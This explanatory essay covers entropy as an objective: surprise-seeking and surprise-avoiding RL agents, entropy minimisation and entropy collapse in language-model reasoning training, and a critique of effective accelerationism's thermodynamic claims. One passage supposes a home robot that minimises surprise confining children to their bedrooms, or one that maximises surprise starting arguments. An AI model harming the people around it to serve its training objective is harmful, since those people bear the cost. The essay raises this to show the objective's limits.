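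payoff = |H − H_random| / H_random

where H is the entropy of the states the agent saw during the game, and H_random is the entropy for an agent that acts at random. Suppose random play gives 100 bits, minimising brings this down to 60, and maximising brings it up to 110. The payoffs are 0.4 and 0.1, so the agent will mostly minimise. The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of the difference. The agent therefore prefers whichever direction lets it change its entropy more.

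They first tested the agent in three simple environments: Maze, Butterflies and Tetris. In Maze, the agent has to find one exit on a map where nothing else moves. In Butterflies, it scores by catching butterflies that fly about at random. Maze and Butterflies each have a small map of 10 by 10 squares and a large one of 32 by 32.

| Environment | Minimiser | Maximiser | Adaptive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
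| Maze | stood still | found the exit | maximised and found the exit |
| Butterflies, large map | caught butterflies | avoided them | minimised and caught more than half |
| Butterflies, small map | caught most of them | avoided them | maximised |
| Tetris | survived | did not solve the game | minimised and survived |

The minimiser caught butterflies because their movement caused surprise. Its model records how often each kind of object has appeared in each square, and a flying butterfly keeps appearing in squares that are usually empty. Catching the butterfly removes it and ends that surprise. In the maze, only the agent moves, so a minimiser can avoid surprise by standing still, which is the dark room problem in practice. The maximiser found the exit because maximising surprise led it to visit as many different squares as possible. In Butterflies, it left the butterflies alone because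 they were a source of surprise.

The results on the small Butterflies map show a weakness in the payoff formula. Butterflies are so easy to catch there that even a random agent catches most of them. Avoiding them changes entropy about as much as catching them, and the adaptive agent learned to avoid them. Hugessen and colleagues also varied the number of butterflies on the large map. The agent avoided them when there were many, kept switching between the two rewards when there were fewer, and caught almost all of them when there were very few. The researchers conclude that the agent does well in all the simple environments, but these results suggest that it does so only when the change it can most easily make is also the one the game rewards.

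The results in Atari-style games were more mixed. In a simplified version of Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the adaptive agent scored about as well as an agent trained on the game's score. It also did well in Breakout. But in Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, an agent trained on the score had about the same entropy as a random one, so controlling entropy helped little. In the original Freeway, where the agents saw the full image, the minimiser scored zero. The adaptive agent scored slightly higher than the maximiser but lower than the agent trained on the score.

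### One reward in place of two

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use small versions of the same two environments to test an agent that doesn't have to choose a sign. They object that switching between opposite rewards keeps changing what the agent is trying to learn. Their agent, PRIME, has a single goal:

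information gain − λ × unavoidable surprise

λ sets how strongly the agent avoids noise. If λ is 0.5, the untried switch in the earlier example is worth 1 and the coin toss is worth −0.5. Once the agent knows what the switch does, its value falls to 0. The agent therefore explores while there is something to learn and then prefers predictable surroundings. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that this one goal produces both surprise-seeking and surprise-avoiding behaviour.

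The experiments compared PRIME with several other agents, including one that uses random network distillation (RND). RND is an older form of curiosity that rewards an agent for reaching states on which one neural network has not yet learned to copy another's output. Each maze figure in the table is an agent's average over its best run of 20 games.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per game | Share of games in which it found the exit |
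|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0 per cent |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1 per cent |
| Rewarded where its models disagree | 1.72 | 100 per cent |
| RND | 3.26 | 100 per cent |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79 per cent |
| Trained on the game's score | 4.11 | 93 per cent |

PRIME did reasonably well in both environments with the same settings, but so did RND, which has no term for avoiding surprise and caught more butterflies than the minimiser. The contrast between minimising and maximising surprise is therefore less clear than it was in 2024, at least on the small map. Furutanpey and Dustdar have not yet compared PRIME directly with the agent that switches rewards.

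PRIME also mostly stopped finding the exit, succeeding in only about 4 per cent of games by the end of training. The other agents with intrinsic rewards declined too. This follows from the goal, because a fully explored maze offers the agent no more information and the exit has no value of its own. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the agent at its peak and then training it on a real task.

PRIME caught butterflies because of how it estimated information gain. In practice, it counted how often it had been in each situation, and situations differed partly by the number of butterflies still alive, so each catch brought it into a less familiar one. Furutanpey and Dustdar describe the agent in this environment as a novelty seeker. The 2024 maximiser also sought surprise, but it avoided butterflies because its model tracked where they were flying. The two agents behaved in opposite ways because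 they represented the same map differently. Berseth and colleagues had also noticed that including or leaving out some of an agent's observations can change what it does.

### Outside the grid

In all of these experiments, a designer had already defined success. A nearly empty Tetris board is predictable, but it is a good result because of the rules of Tetris. The experiments can show whether minimising or maximising surprise helps with a given score, but not that low or high entropy is worth having without one. The environments also restart after every game and contain nothing that an agent could harm.

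In a home, much of the surprise would come from the people who live there. A robot that minimised surprise would have a reason to keep the children in their bedrooms, just as the agent on the grid had a reason to remove the butterflies. A robot that maximised surprise might let them out, but would also have a reason to start arguments. Friston's reply to the dark-room problem suggests giving the robot a model that predicts that children will run about. Someone would then have to decide how much running about the model should predict, because the goal of minimising surprise doesn't determine this.

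Berseth and colleagues also tried adding their reward for avoiding surprise to an ordinary task reward. With the extra reward, a simulated humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less often. They suggest that a penalty for surprise might also discourage strange behaviour the designer didn't intend. Low entropy is useful in learning to walk because falling is both surprising and unwanted, but the same penalty could hinder a robot that was learning to do somersaults.

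## Language-model training and the entropy of the model's own choices

In language-model training, the entropy that engineers watch most closely is policy entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next words. In 2025, several groups raised models' mathematics scores by training them only to lower this entropy. Others reported that ordinary training already lowers it so far that models stop improving.

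### Policy entropy with four words

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of only four words. At each step, it assigns each word a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The policy entropy is the Shannon entropy of these four probabilities.

| Model | yes | no | perhaps | never | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2 bits |
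| Leaning towards "yes" | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.36 bits |
| Confident | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.24 bits |

For the confident model, "yes" contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or 0.04 bits, and each of the other words contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or 0.07 bits. A real model chooses among 100,000 or more tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Researchers average the entropy over every step of many answers.

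In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes several answers to each problem and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

Earlier reinforcement-learning methods often added a bonus for entropy, so that the agent maximised

reward + α × policy entropy

where α sets the size of the bonus. A simulated robot that starts out knowing nothing may find one poor way of moving and repeat it for ever, and the bonus keeps it trying others. A language model has already learned a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may have less need to try things at random. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, therefore tested the opposite sign.

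### Training a model only to be more certain

The experiments used seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training set had 35,000 maths problems and 25,000 coding problems. Some models learned from correct answers through standard methods, including two reinforcement-learning methods, RLOO and GRPO. Others were trained without information about whether their answers were correct. Training adjusted one of these models' parameters directly to lower the entropy of its answers, and another model received low entropy as its only reward.

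| Training | Uses correct answers | Average on five maths tests | Average on two coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Imitating worked solutions | yes | 25.7% | 18.3% |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| Lowering entropy directly | no | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Rewarding low entropy | no | 42.9% | 27.0% |

A third method sharpens the probabilities of each next token while the model is answering, without changing its parameters. It stops when entropy reaches a set minimum, because going further would amount to always choosing the most likely token. On the main problems of SciCode, a test of scientific programming, this method raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4.6 to 10.7 per cent. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 9.2 per cent.

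Agarwal and colleagues offer the explanation that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. Suppose a model gives one of four possible answers a probability of 40 per cent and the other three 20 per cent each. A simple way to lower the entropy is to square each probability and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

| | Entropy | Chance of a right answer, if the favourite is right | Chance of a right answer, if the favourite is wrong |
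|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.92 bits | 40% | 20% |
| Squared once | 1.66 bits | 57% | 14% |
| Squared twice | 0.88 bits | 84% | 5% |

In this example, the average score goes up as long as the model's favourite answer is right on more than a quarter of the questions. The model gives the right answer more often on questions where that answer was already its favourite, and less often on the rest, without learning any new mathematics.

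The method should therefore fail where a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, and it did in two such cases. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that is weaker at mathematics, averaged 19.6 per cent on the five maths tests before further training, at most 20.5 after entropy minimisation, and 25.6 after RLOO. In the second case, a Qwen model had to predict from a person's earlier statements whether that person would agree with a new one. Entropy minimisation raised its accuracy from 65.9 per cent to at most 66.3.

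### One problem and ten steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained on a single problem for ten steps. They trained 13,440 models because the results varied so much from run to run. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six tests of mathematics, logic and coding rose from 29.2 to 51.1 per cent. A model trained by reinforcement learning on 129,000 problems also scored 51.1 per cent.

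The researchers chose a problem that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The training used no correct answers, but choosing the problem required them, because someone had to mark the model's attempts. One such problem asks what wind speed gives a pressure of 32 pounds on a sail of 4 square feet. The dataset lists the answer as 12.8 miles per hour, although the formula in the question gives the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.7. This error could not have misdirected the training, which never used the listed answer.

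The score of 51.1 is probably closer to a best case than a typical result. With identical settings, average maths scores differed by up to a factor of two depending on the random seed, and Gao and colleagues preferred a sampling setting with more variable results because its best scores were higher. Scores also fell after about the tenth step, although entropy kept falling. When they applied the method to a model already trained with reinforcement learning, its average dropped from 49.3 to 44.5. They conclude that entropy minimisation reshapes what a model already knows and does not teach it anything.

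Qwen's original training data may have included the test questions, in which case making the model more certain would mostly help it reproduce memorized answers. A 2026 version of the study, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, addresses this possibility with a seven-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on data from which the researchers had removed overlaps with the test questions. It reports substantial gains for this model too.

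In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) also improved models from several families by training them to lower their token entropy. They found that confidence in the last tokens of an answer correlated best with accuracy. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* lowers the entropy over meanings instead of tokens, so that "0.5" and "one half" count as the same answer. Training this way, without any correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on maths tests from 33.7 to 51.6 per cent.

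Training a model to raise its entropy can also improve its performance. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an earlier experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B only to raise its entropy, and its performance on a set of 500 maths problems improved by 27.4 per cent. The improvement doesn't last, and training of this kind eventually ruins the model. But if briefly raising or lowering entropy helps, lower entropy can't be the whole reason for the gains. Some of them may come from fixing superficial faults in the original model, such as putting a correct answer in a form that the marking program doesn't recognise.

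### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers also lowers entropy, even when that is not the aim. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven models from four families, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. On average, 73 per cent of the lost entropy and 76 per cent of the improvement in scores came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Entropy then fell towards zero and scores levelled off, a pattern researchers call entropy collapse.

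To see why rewarded updates narrow the distribution, suppose a model has to choose between two tokens and gives them 90 and 10 per cent, an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the likely token appears in a right answer and training raises it to 95 per cent, the entropy falls to 0.29 bits. If the unlikely token appears in a right answer and rises to 20 per cent, the entropy goes up to 0.72 bits. Penalties have the reverse effects. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, set out the four cases:

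| | In a right answer | In a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Likely tokens turn up more often, and in a capable model they are usually part of right answers, so training tends to reinforce tokens that were already likely. The link between confidence and correctness that makes entropy minimisation work therefore also makes ordinary training lower entropy. Hao and colleagues confirmed part of this explanation by training on right answers alone, which made entropy collapse quickly, and on wrong answers alone, which kept it high.

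Cui and colleagues found that a simple curve fitted their results:

accuracy = b − a × e^H

H is the policy entropy in nats, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. If a is 10 percentage points and b is 60, accuracy is 43.5 per cent at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48.9 per cent at 0.1, and 50 per cent, its maximum, at zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of training predicted the Qwen models' accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

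They describe this as trading entropy for reward, and say that the law may not be universal. Entropy and accuracy both change fast early in training and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if the loss of entropy did not cause the ceiling on accuracy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by applying an entropy bonus only when entropy fell below its value before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. The model's accuracy on a competition maths test kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus. In this case, at least, the model improved without a lasting loss of entropy.

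A collapse in entropy should slow learning, for two reasons. First, training scores each answer against the average for the same problem. If two of eight answers are right, those two get a large positive score and the other six a smaller negative one. If all eight are the same, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Second, a mathematical result shows that without entropy control, the size of the learning signal is at most twice the entropy, so the signal vanishes as the entropy does.

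Jin and colleagues also provide the best evidence on diversity and calibration. They trained the same model with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002; the negative value speeds up the collapse. Lower entropy went with less varied answers. A well-calibrated model gives higher probability to its right answers than to its wrong ones, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly did so before training. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller, so confidence became a poorer guide to correctness. This effect was strongest with the negative coefficient and weakest with the largest positive one. Because the researchers changed the entropy term directly, this is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models. The loss of calibration may help explain why entropy minimisation did harm after reinforcement learning, since that method relies on confidence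 being a good guide to correctness.

### Controlling the entropy

The obvious remedy is the old entropy bonus, but its size is hard to set. When Cui and colleagues tried it, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, and 0.01 made the entropy explode. At 0.005 the entropy was stable, but the model did no better than with other methods.

The researchers focused on the few tokens that most strongly combine high probability with high reward. On their measure of this combination, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens scored nearly 2,000 times the average. Penalising large changes to such tokens, a tiny fraction of the total, kept the entropy more than ten times higher than in ordinary training. Average accuracy over seven maths tests rose from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent for a seven-billion-parameter model and from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one.

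Another remedy, known as clip-higher, lets each update raise a token's probability further. GRPO normally stops rewarding a token once an update has raised its probability by 20 per cent of its starting value, so a token at 80 per cent can reach about 96 per cent, while one at 1 per cent can reach only 1.2 per cent. Clip-higher raises the limit to 28 per cent, which lets rare tokens in right answers gain more probability. Jin and colleagues found that this prevented collapse, but in experiments by Cui and colleagues, training with it later became unstable.

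Work in 2026 has tried to control entropy more finely. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found that training a Qwen model with GRPO reduced its entropy from about 0.25 nats to almost zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. Their method estimates whether each token's update will raise or lower the entropy, then rescales the two groups of updates so that they balance. If the entropy-lowering updates add up to 3 units and the entropy-raising ones to 1, it halves the first group and multiplies the second by 1.5, so both total 1.5. They report that it gave the best results of the methods they compared, on two models and six maths tests.

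Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, vary entropy during training rather than holding it steady. They want it high early on, so that the model explores, and lower towards the end, so that its answers become reliable. They tested three schedules, in which entropy rises and then falls; falls, rises and falls again; or swings up and down within a narrowing range. They report that these schedules reduced entropy collapse and improved scores.

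Training can also raise a model's entropy before reinforcement learning begins. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, trained models on correct solutions from a stronger model, choosing solutions to which their own model had assigned low probability. One version also made the model's most confident mistakes less likely. Before reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on the unlikely solutions averaged 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent after conventional training. Most of the lead remained after reinforcement learning, when the averages were 28.4 and 22.7 per cent.

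These groups disagree about how to measure the problem and how to treat it. Hao and colleagues tested Cui and colleagues' formula for changes in entropy against the actual changes and found a rank correlation of 0.04 to 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their own formula. That casts doubt on the explanation for the earlier method, though not on its scores. Hao and colleagues also found that giving extra reward to high-entropy tokens, which several groups had proposed as a remedy, can speed up a collapse because such tokens tend to cause larger changes in entropy in either direction. Xu and colleagues say entropy bonuses can overwhelm the reward, but an adaptive bonus worked for Jin and colleagues. Nobody has established an ideal level of entropy. Cui and colleagues could raise or lower it but saw no relation between the level they set and the model's performance.

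### When each sign helps

Whether entropy in a model's choices is good or bad depends partly on how many attempts it gets at each problem. Suppose one model always solves the same 60 problems out of 100 and never the rest, while a second has a 40 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With one attempt per problem, the first model scores 60 and the second about 40. With 64 attempts and a program that recognises a right answer, the first still scores 60, but the second will almost certainly solve all 100.

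The training runs by Jin and colleagues show some of this pattern. On one set of competition problems, entropy had a correlation of −0.13 with average accuracy but 0.59 with the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts. On a coding test, both correlations were negative, at −0.89 and −0.19, so variety does not always help, even with many attempts.

The sign also affects how a decider treats risk. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in a theory of choice unrelated to language models. Suppose three routes to work have delays of 0, 1 and 10 minutes. Two commuters each accept an average delay of 0.4 minutes a day to keep trying the alternatives, and neither takes a slower route more often than a faster one.

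| | No delay | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises entropy | 92.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Maximises entropy | 62.8% | 36.9% | 0.3% |

Allahverdyan and colleagues call the minimiser risk-averse because it concentrates on the best option, and they call the maximiser risk-seeking. They use these words in a narrow sense, since the minimiser takes the worst route about twelve times as often as the maximiser does. The maximiser divides its choices much more evenly between the two fast routes and rarely takes the slow one.

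Lowering a language model's entropy is most useful near the end of training, when the model is already good at a task, its confidence is a fair guide to whether it is right, and users will see only one answer. Raising or preserving entropy is more useful while the model still has new solutions to find and a program can check which ones are correct. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, and from small open models of 2024 and 2025. Neither conclusion carries over easily to open-ended requests, such as one for a poem, because they have no checkable answer.

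The entropy term is a setting that engineers choose. They can reverse its sign between runs, as Jin and colleagues did, or change it on a schedule during a run. The third method from Agarwal and colleagues lowers the entropy of a trained model's answers without changing the model. A model that learned to write varied proofs under an entropy bonus was rewarded for uncertainty about its next token. That reward gives it no reason to make trains less predictable when it draws up a railway timetable.

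## Entropy as the direction of history: effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc, is a movement of technologists who base their goals on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase. Its founders argue that physics favours whatever captures and uses the most energy, that intelligence does this best, and that people should therefore help intelligence and technology to grow.

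The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement to May 2022, when a Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced it. In December 2023, *Forbes* identified the account's owner as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, which develops computer hardware based on thermodynamics. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a post in which he mocks people who claim to be building an artificial god and adds, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

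### From free energy to free markets

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the movement's account of its physics, starts with the work of the physicist Jeremy England, which it reads as showing that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it into more entropy. Living things replicate because more copies use up free energy faster. Evolution is a special case of this, and intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation. An animal can learn where food is in an afternoon, while natural selection takes generations. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people, and capitalism moves resources to the ones that use them best.

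After describing this process, the *Notes* declare that one goal of e/acc is to help it accelerate, which they call following the "will of the universe". In practice this means light regulation, open competition, and no special preference for biological intelligence.

The case for competition rests on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. If half the animals in a population have one offspring each and half have three, and the offspring take after their parents, the average rises from 2 to 2.5 in the next generation. If every animal has two, the average stays at 2. The theorem applies to whatever helps a thing multiply, so a market of varied companies will also select for fraud if fraud is profitable.

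### Growth or entropy?

The *Notes* state the aim of e/acc as a larger and smarter civilisation that finds free energy and converts it to "utility". Critics often sum up e/acc as the wish to maximise entropy, but the *Notes* don't use that phrase. The closest they come is to call it "more optimal", thermodynamically speaking, to have more entities turning free energy into entropy faster. Studio Dirt quotes another version of the aim, to "maximize the probability of the technocapital singularity", the movement's name for the limit towards which technology and markets are heading.

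Verdon goes further in a 2023 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He says that "the universe wants to produce more entropy" and that life is good at producing it. He also says that e/acc is "pushing for entropy, novelty, disruption", but there he means variety in ideas, companies and cultures, which he wants to balance against constraint. This variety is different from the entropy of heat, since a dictatorship that runs on coal produces plenty of heat but very little variety.

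Verdon later debated Connor Leahy, who campaigns for limits on AI. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Verdon briefly but clearly admitted that free energy and growth are not his only final goals. Mowshowitz also complains that Verdon kept moving between reasonable claims and much bolder ones.

The fairest reading is that the founders want growth and use entropy to explain why growth is natural. Critics exaggerate when they say the founders want maximum entropy, but the mistake is somewhat understandable, because the physics that is supposed to support the goal has a term for entropy and none for utility, consciousness or civilisation.

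### A process and its reversal

England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It applies to a system that exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature T while some outside force, such as light or shaking, drives it. For any detailed sequence of events,

P(forward) ÷ P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

where Q is the heat the system gives off. The reverse is the same film run backwards, starting from the final state with every velocity and the outside force reversed. Each bit of entropy released to the surroundings doubles the ratio, so a process that releases 10 bits is 1,024 times likelier than its reversal. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop gives about 0.3 joules to the cloth. At room temperature, the chance of the cloth returning that heat and sending the ball back is about one in 10 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁹.

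Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, extend this to macrostates and compare two outcomes, A and B, that could follow from the same start:

log [P(A) ÷ P(B)] = Δ internal entropy + Δ log(chance of reversal) + Δ average dissipation − Δ fluctuations

Each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B. Internal entropy favours outcomes with more possible arrangements, as it does without any driving force. The chance of reversal depends on the barriers along the way, because a low barrier makes movement easier in both directions. Dissipation is the heat released on the way to the outcome, expressed as entropy. The last term penalises outcomes where that heat varies. A route that always releases 20 bits counts as 20, but one that releases 10 bits half the time and 30 the other half counts as only 11.

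The claim that the universe exponentially favours dissipation keeps one of these terms and drops the other three. Here are two outcomes that both obey Crooks's relation:

| Outcome | Chance of happening | Entropy released | Chance of the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 1,000 | 20 bits | about 1 in a billion |
| B | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 in 4 |

A releases twenty times as much entropy as B, yet B is 500 times more likely. The exponential compares each outcome with its own reversal, not A with B. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) makes this point against any simple reading of England. The review *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) concludes that systems are more likely to follow trajectories with higher dissipation, but that holds only if the other terms are equal.

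Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that using their equation seems to require knowing the probability of every reversal, in which case one might as well simulate the whole system and see what happens. They argue that if we divide the possible arrangements into groups of equal size that are equally easy to reach, the likelier ones will be those that form through large and reliable dissipation. They present this as a general tendency in driven systems of many particles. It describes which structures form, but doesn't give anyone a reason to build them.

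### What happens on the way

England also derived a limit on how fast a replicator can grow, which the 2019 review gives as

maximum growth rate = decay rate × e^(entropy released per copy)

with the entropy in units of k and the replicator's own change in entropy included. If something falls apart about once in a thousand days and each act of copying produces 5 bits of entropy in total, it can make at most 32 copies in that time. More dissipation permits faster growth, while greater durability lowers the limit. But a limit isn't a push. Raising the speed limit on a road doesn't make a tractor go faster.

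The evidence that driven systems sometimes adapt in England's sense comes mainly from small models. Kachman, Owen and England simulated a "toy chemical" system in which particles could form and break bonds while a regular force pushed them. Structures emerged that resonated with the force, and the extra work they absorbed helped to stabilise them. *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) extends the idea to a quantum system with three energy levels, and finds that the favoured state is the one reached by absorbing the most work and giving off the most heat. These results show that the mechanism can operate in systems far simpler than a civilisation.

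England's theory can favour a state whose history involved dissipating a lot of energy, even if the state dissipates none now. For example, a storm wave might throw a pebble over a ridge into a hollow at the pebble's original height. The pebble absorbs the wave's energy, loses it as heat and sound when it lands, and stays in the hollow because ordinary waves can't reach it. The e/acc argument, however, depends on things that keep capturing more energy forever.

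### A tree, a planet and a black hole

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether England's theory predicts a future full of intelligent life. It finds no mistake in the derivation but argues that the theory predicts very little about anything as complicated as a biosphere.

One of the post's examples is a tree sealed off from everything except sunlight and heat. The leaves turn some of the light into sugar, the tree burns the sugar, and all the energy eventually becomes heat. Without the tree, the light would warm the soil instead. Either way, a square metre of ground that absorbs 200 watts at 290 kelvin releases about 0.7 joules per kelvin of entropy every second. A wood is often darker and cooler than bare ground, so it may produce somewhat more entropy, but this has little to do with intelligence. Painting the Sahara black would also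 raise the Earth's entropy production, because desert sand reflects about 40 per cent of the sunlight that falls on it.

The same holds for planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so the two receive roughly the same total amount of sunlight. Mercury turns it into heat without living things. Whether a planet develops life depends on its chemistry, which enters the equation through the terms for internal states and reversals, and filling in those terms would require studying the chemistry.

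Intelligence can, however, open energy stores that algae can't. Uranium split in reactors would otherwise have stayed in the ground for billions of years, and the post concedes that splitting it releases energy nothing else on Earth would have released. But all human energy use is currently about one six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Intelligence also makes it possible to leave a store unused, as the sleeping civilisations of the aestivation argument would do while they wait for the universe to cool.

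The theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside the universe is driving it. And if the goal is to maximize total entropy, life is a poor way to do it. The post's author remarks that in most cases "what maximizes entropy is just disappearing forever towards a gravitational singularity". Burning a kilogram of sugar raises entropy by about 4 × 10²⁷ units of Boltzmann's constant, while dropping it into a black hole with the mass of the Sun raises entropy by about 10⁴⁷.

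### A woodpile

Much of the argument over e/acc confuses three separate ideas: producing entropy, producing it as fast as possible, and ending with as much of it as possible. A pile of a thousand one-kilogram logs illustrates the difference. Each log holds about 16 megajoules of energy, all of which ends up as heat in outdoor air at 280 kelvin.

| What happens to the logs | Time taken | Total entropy produced | Average rate |
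|---|---|---|---|
| They rot | 20 years | 57 million J/K | 0.09 J/K per second |
| They heat a house | 100 days | 57 million J/K | 6.6 J/K per second |
| They burn in a bonfire | 5 hours | 57 million J/K | 3,200 J/K per second |

The second law permits all of these, as well as leaving the logs in a dry shed. Someone who wanted to produce entropy as fast as possible would light the bonfire, while someone who cared only about the final total would rank the three equally and above the shed.

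The principle of maximum entropy production is a scientific hypothesis that a driven system with many possible steady states will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest. The classic application is to climate. Suppose the tropics would be at 300 kelvin and the poles at 250 if no heat flowed between them, and each unit of flow cools the tropics by one degree and warms the poles by one. Heat transport produces no entropy when nothing flows, or when 25 units flow and the temperatures are equal. It produces the most at about 12.5 units, which leaves the tropics near 288 kelvin and the poles near 262. In 1975 the Australian physicist Garth Paltridge used this kind of reasoning to get a roughly realistic climate from a very simple model.

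The principle has worked for some systems, but nobody has derived it for driven systems in general. Ilya Prigogine proved that, for systems close to equilibrium, the steady state is the one with the lowest entropy production. The principle and the theorem compare different sets of alternatives, so they don't contradict each other, but together they make it hard to claim that entropy production always tends in one direction. Neither predicts how an intelligent species will use its stored fuel.

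### Fifty children and a distant star

About a decade before e/acc began, LessWrong readers argued over a similar idea in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *In Praise of Boredom*. Yudkowsky argues that people want a steady supply of new experiences for its own sake, whereas a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would explore until it found the best method, then repeat it forever. Tim Tyler replied that any agent with a lot left to search has a practical use for something like boredom. He added that our own civilisation maximises entropy instead of paperclips, which "hardly seems much more interesting".

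Tyler was right about exploration, but Yudkowsky had already allowed for it. The practical need for novelty shrinks as the search runs out, but people would still want it. The remark about entropy started a longer quarrel. A critic posting as Ghatanathoah answered that people are trying to have fun, and they raise entropy only as a side effect, much as cows give off methane. Tyler replied that human brains are only one of several forces, along with genes, markets and machines. He also said that pleasure exists because it helps organisms reproduce, and that they reproduce because this is the best way to maximise entropy.

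Markets produce results that nobody intended, so Tyler reasonably looked beyond what individuals want, but an unintended result isn't a goal. His second "because" also holds only if maximum entropy production is a general law of nature.

Carl Shulman, another commenter, pressed him on that. He asked whether the Earth produces much more entropy than lifeless Venus, and pointed out that grazing animals reduce photosynthesis by eating plants. He also said the principle couldn't predict whether our descendants would use up the solar system quickly or make it last. Tyler answered that animals had eventually led to oil drilling and nuclear power, and that a statistical principle could shed light on such questions without settling them. Shulman had the stronger argument, because if the principle fits both outcomes equally well, it isn't evidence that civilisation maximises anything.

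Ghatanathoah then asked whether you would torture fifty children if aliens offered, in return, to blow up a star far from any living thing. The explosion would produce far more entropy than the children ever could. Tyler replied that maximising entropy doesn't call for blowing things up, because explosions can destroy living systems that would have gone on to produce more. This didn't answer the question, since the star was nowhere near any living systems. Anyone who holds entropy as a final goal must either accept the offer or admit that something matters more. The example also counts slightly against Tyler's factual claim, since a civilisation whose members would refuse the offer produces less entropy than it could.

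The critic's last charge was that Tyler kept inferring what is good from what is common in nature. Tyler replied that he had only described how ecosystems behave, to show that processes with simple targets can have complex results. Ghatanathoah accepted that this description made no moral claim, but noted that Tyler had also warned of a "screwed-up civilisation" and denied that a future with merely practical boredom would be worthless. The charge that Tyler had made value judgments was therefore fair. But those judgments didn't favour entropy, and nothing he wrote in the exchange tells anyone to produce more of it, so the charge that he thought people had a duty to raise entropy was unfair. He could have settled the matter by saying that he would turn the aliens down, as another commenter suggested.

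### From what nature does to what people should do

Verdon makes the value judgment that Tyler denied making. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that adaptation based on thermodynamics got us here, and that "that process is good and we should keep it going", which he calls the movement's core thesis. The physics covers how we got here, but Verdon adds the judgment that the process is good.

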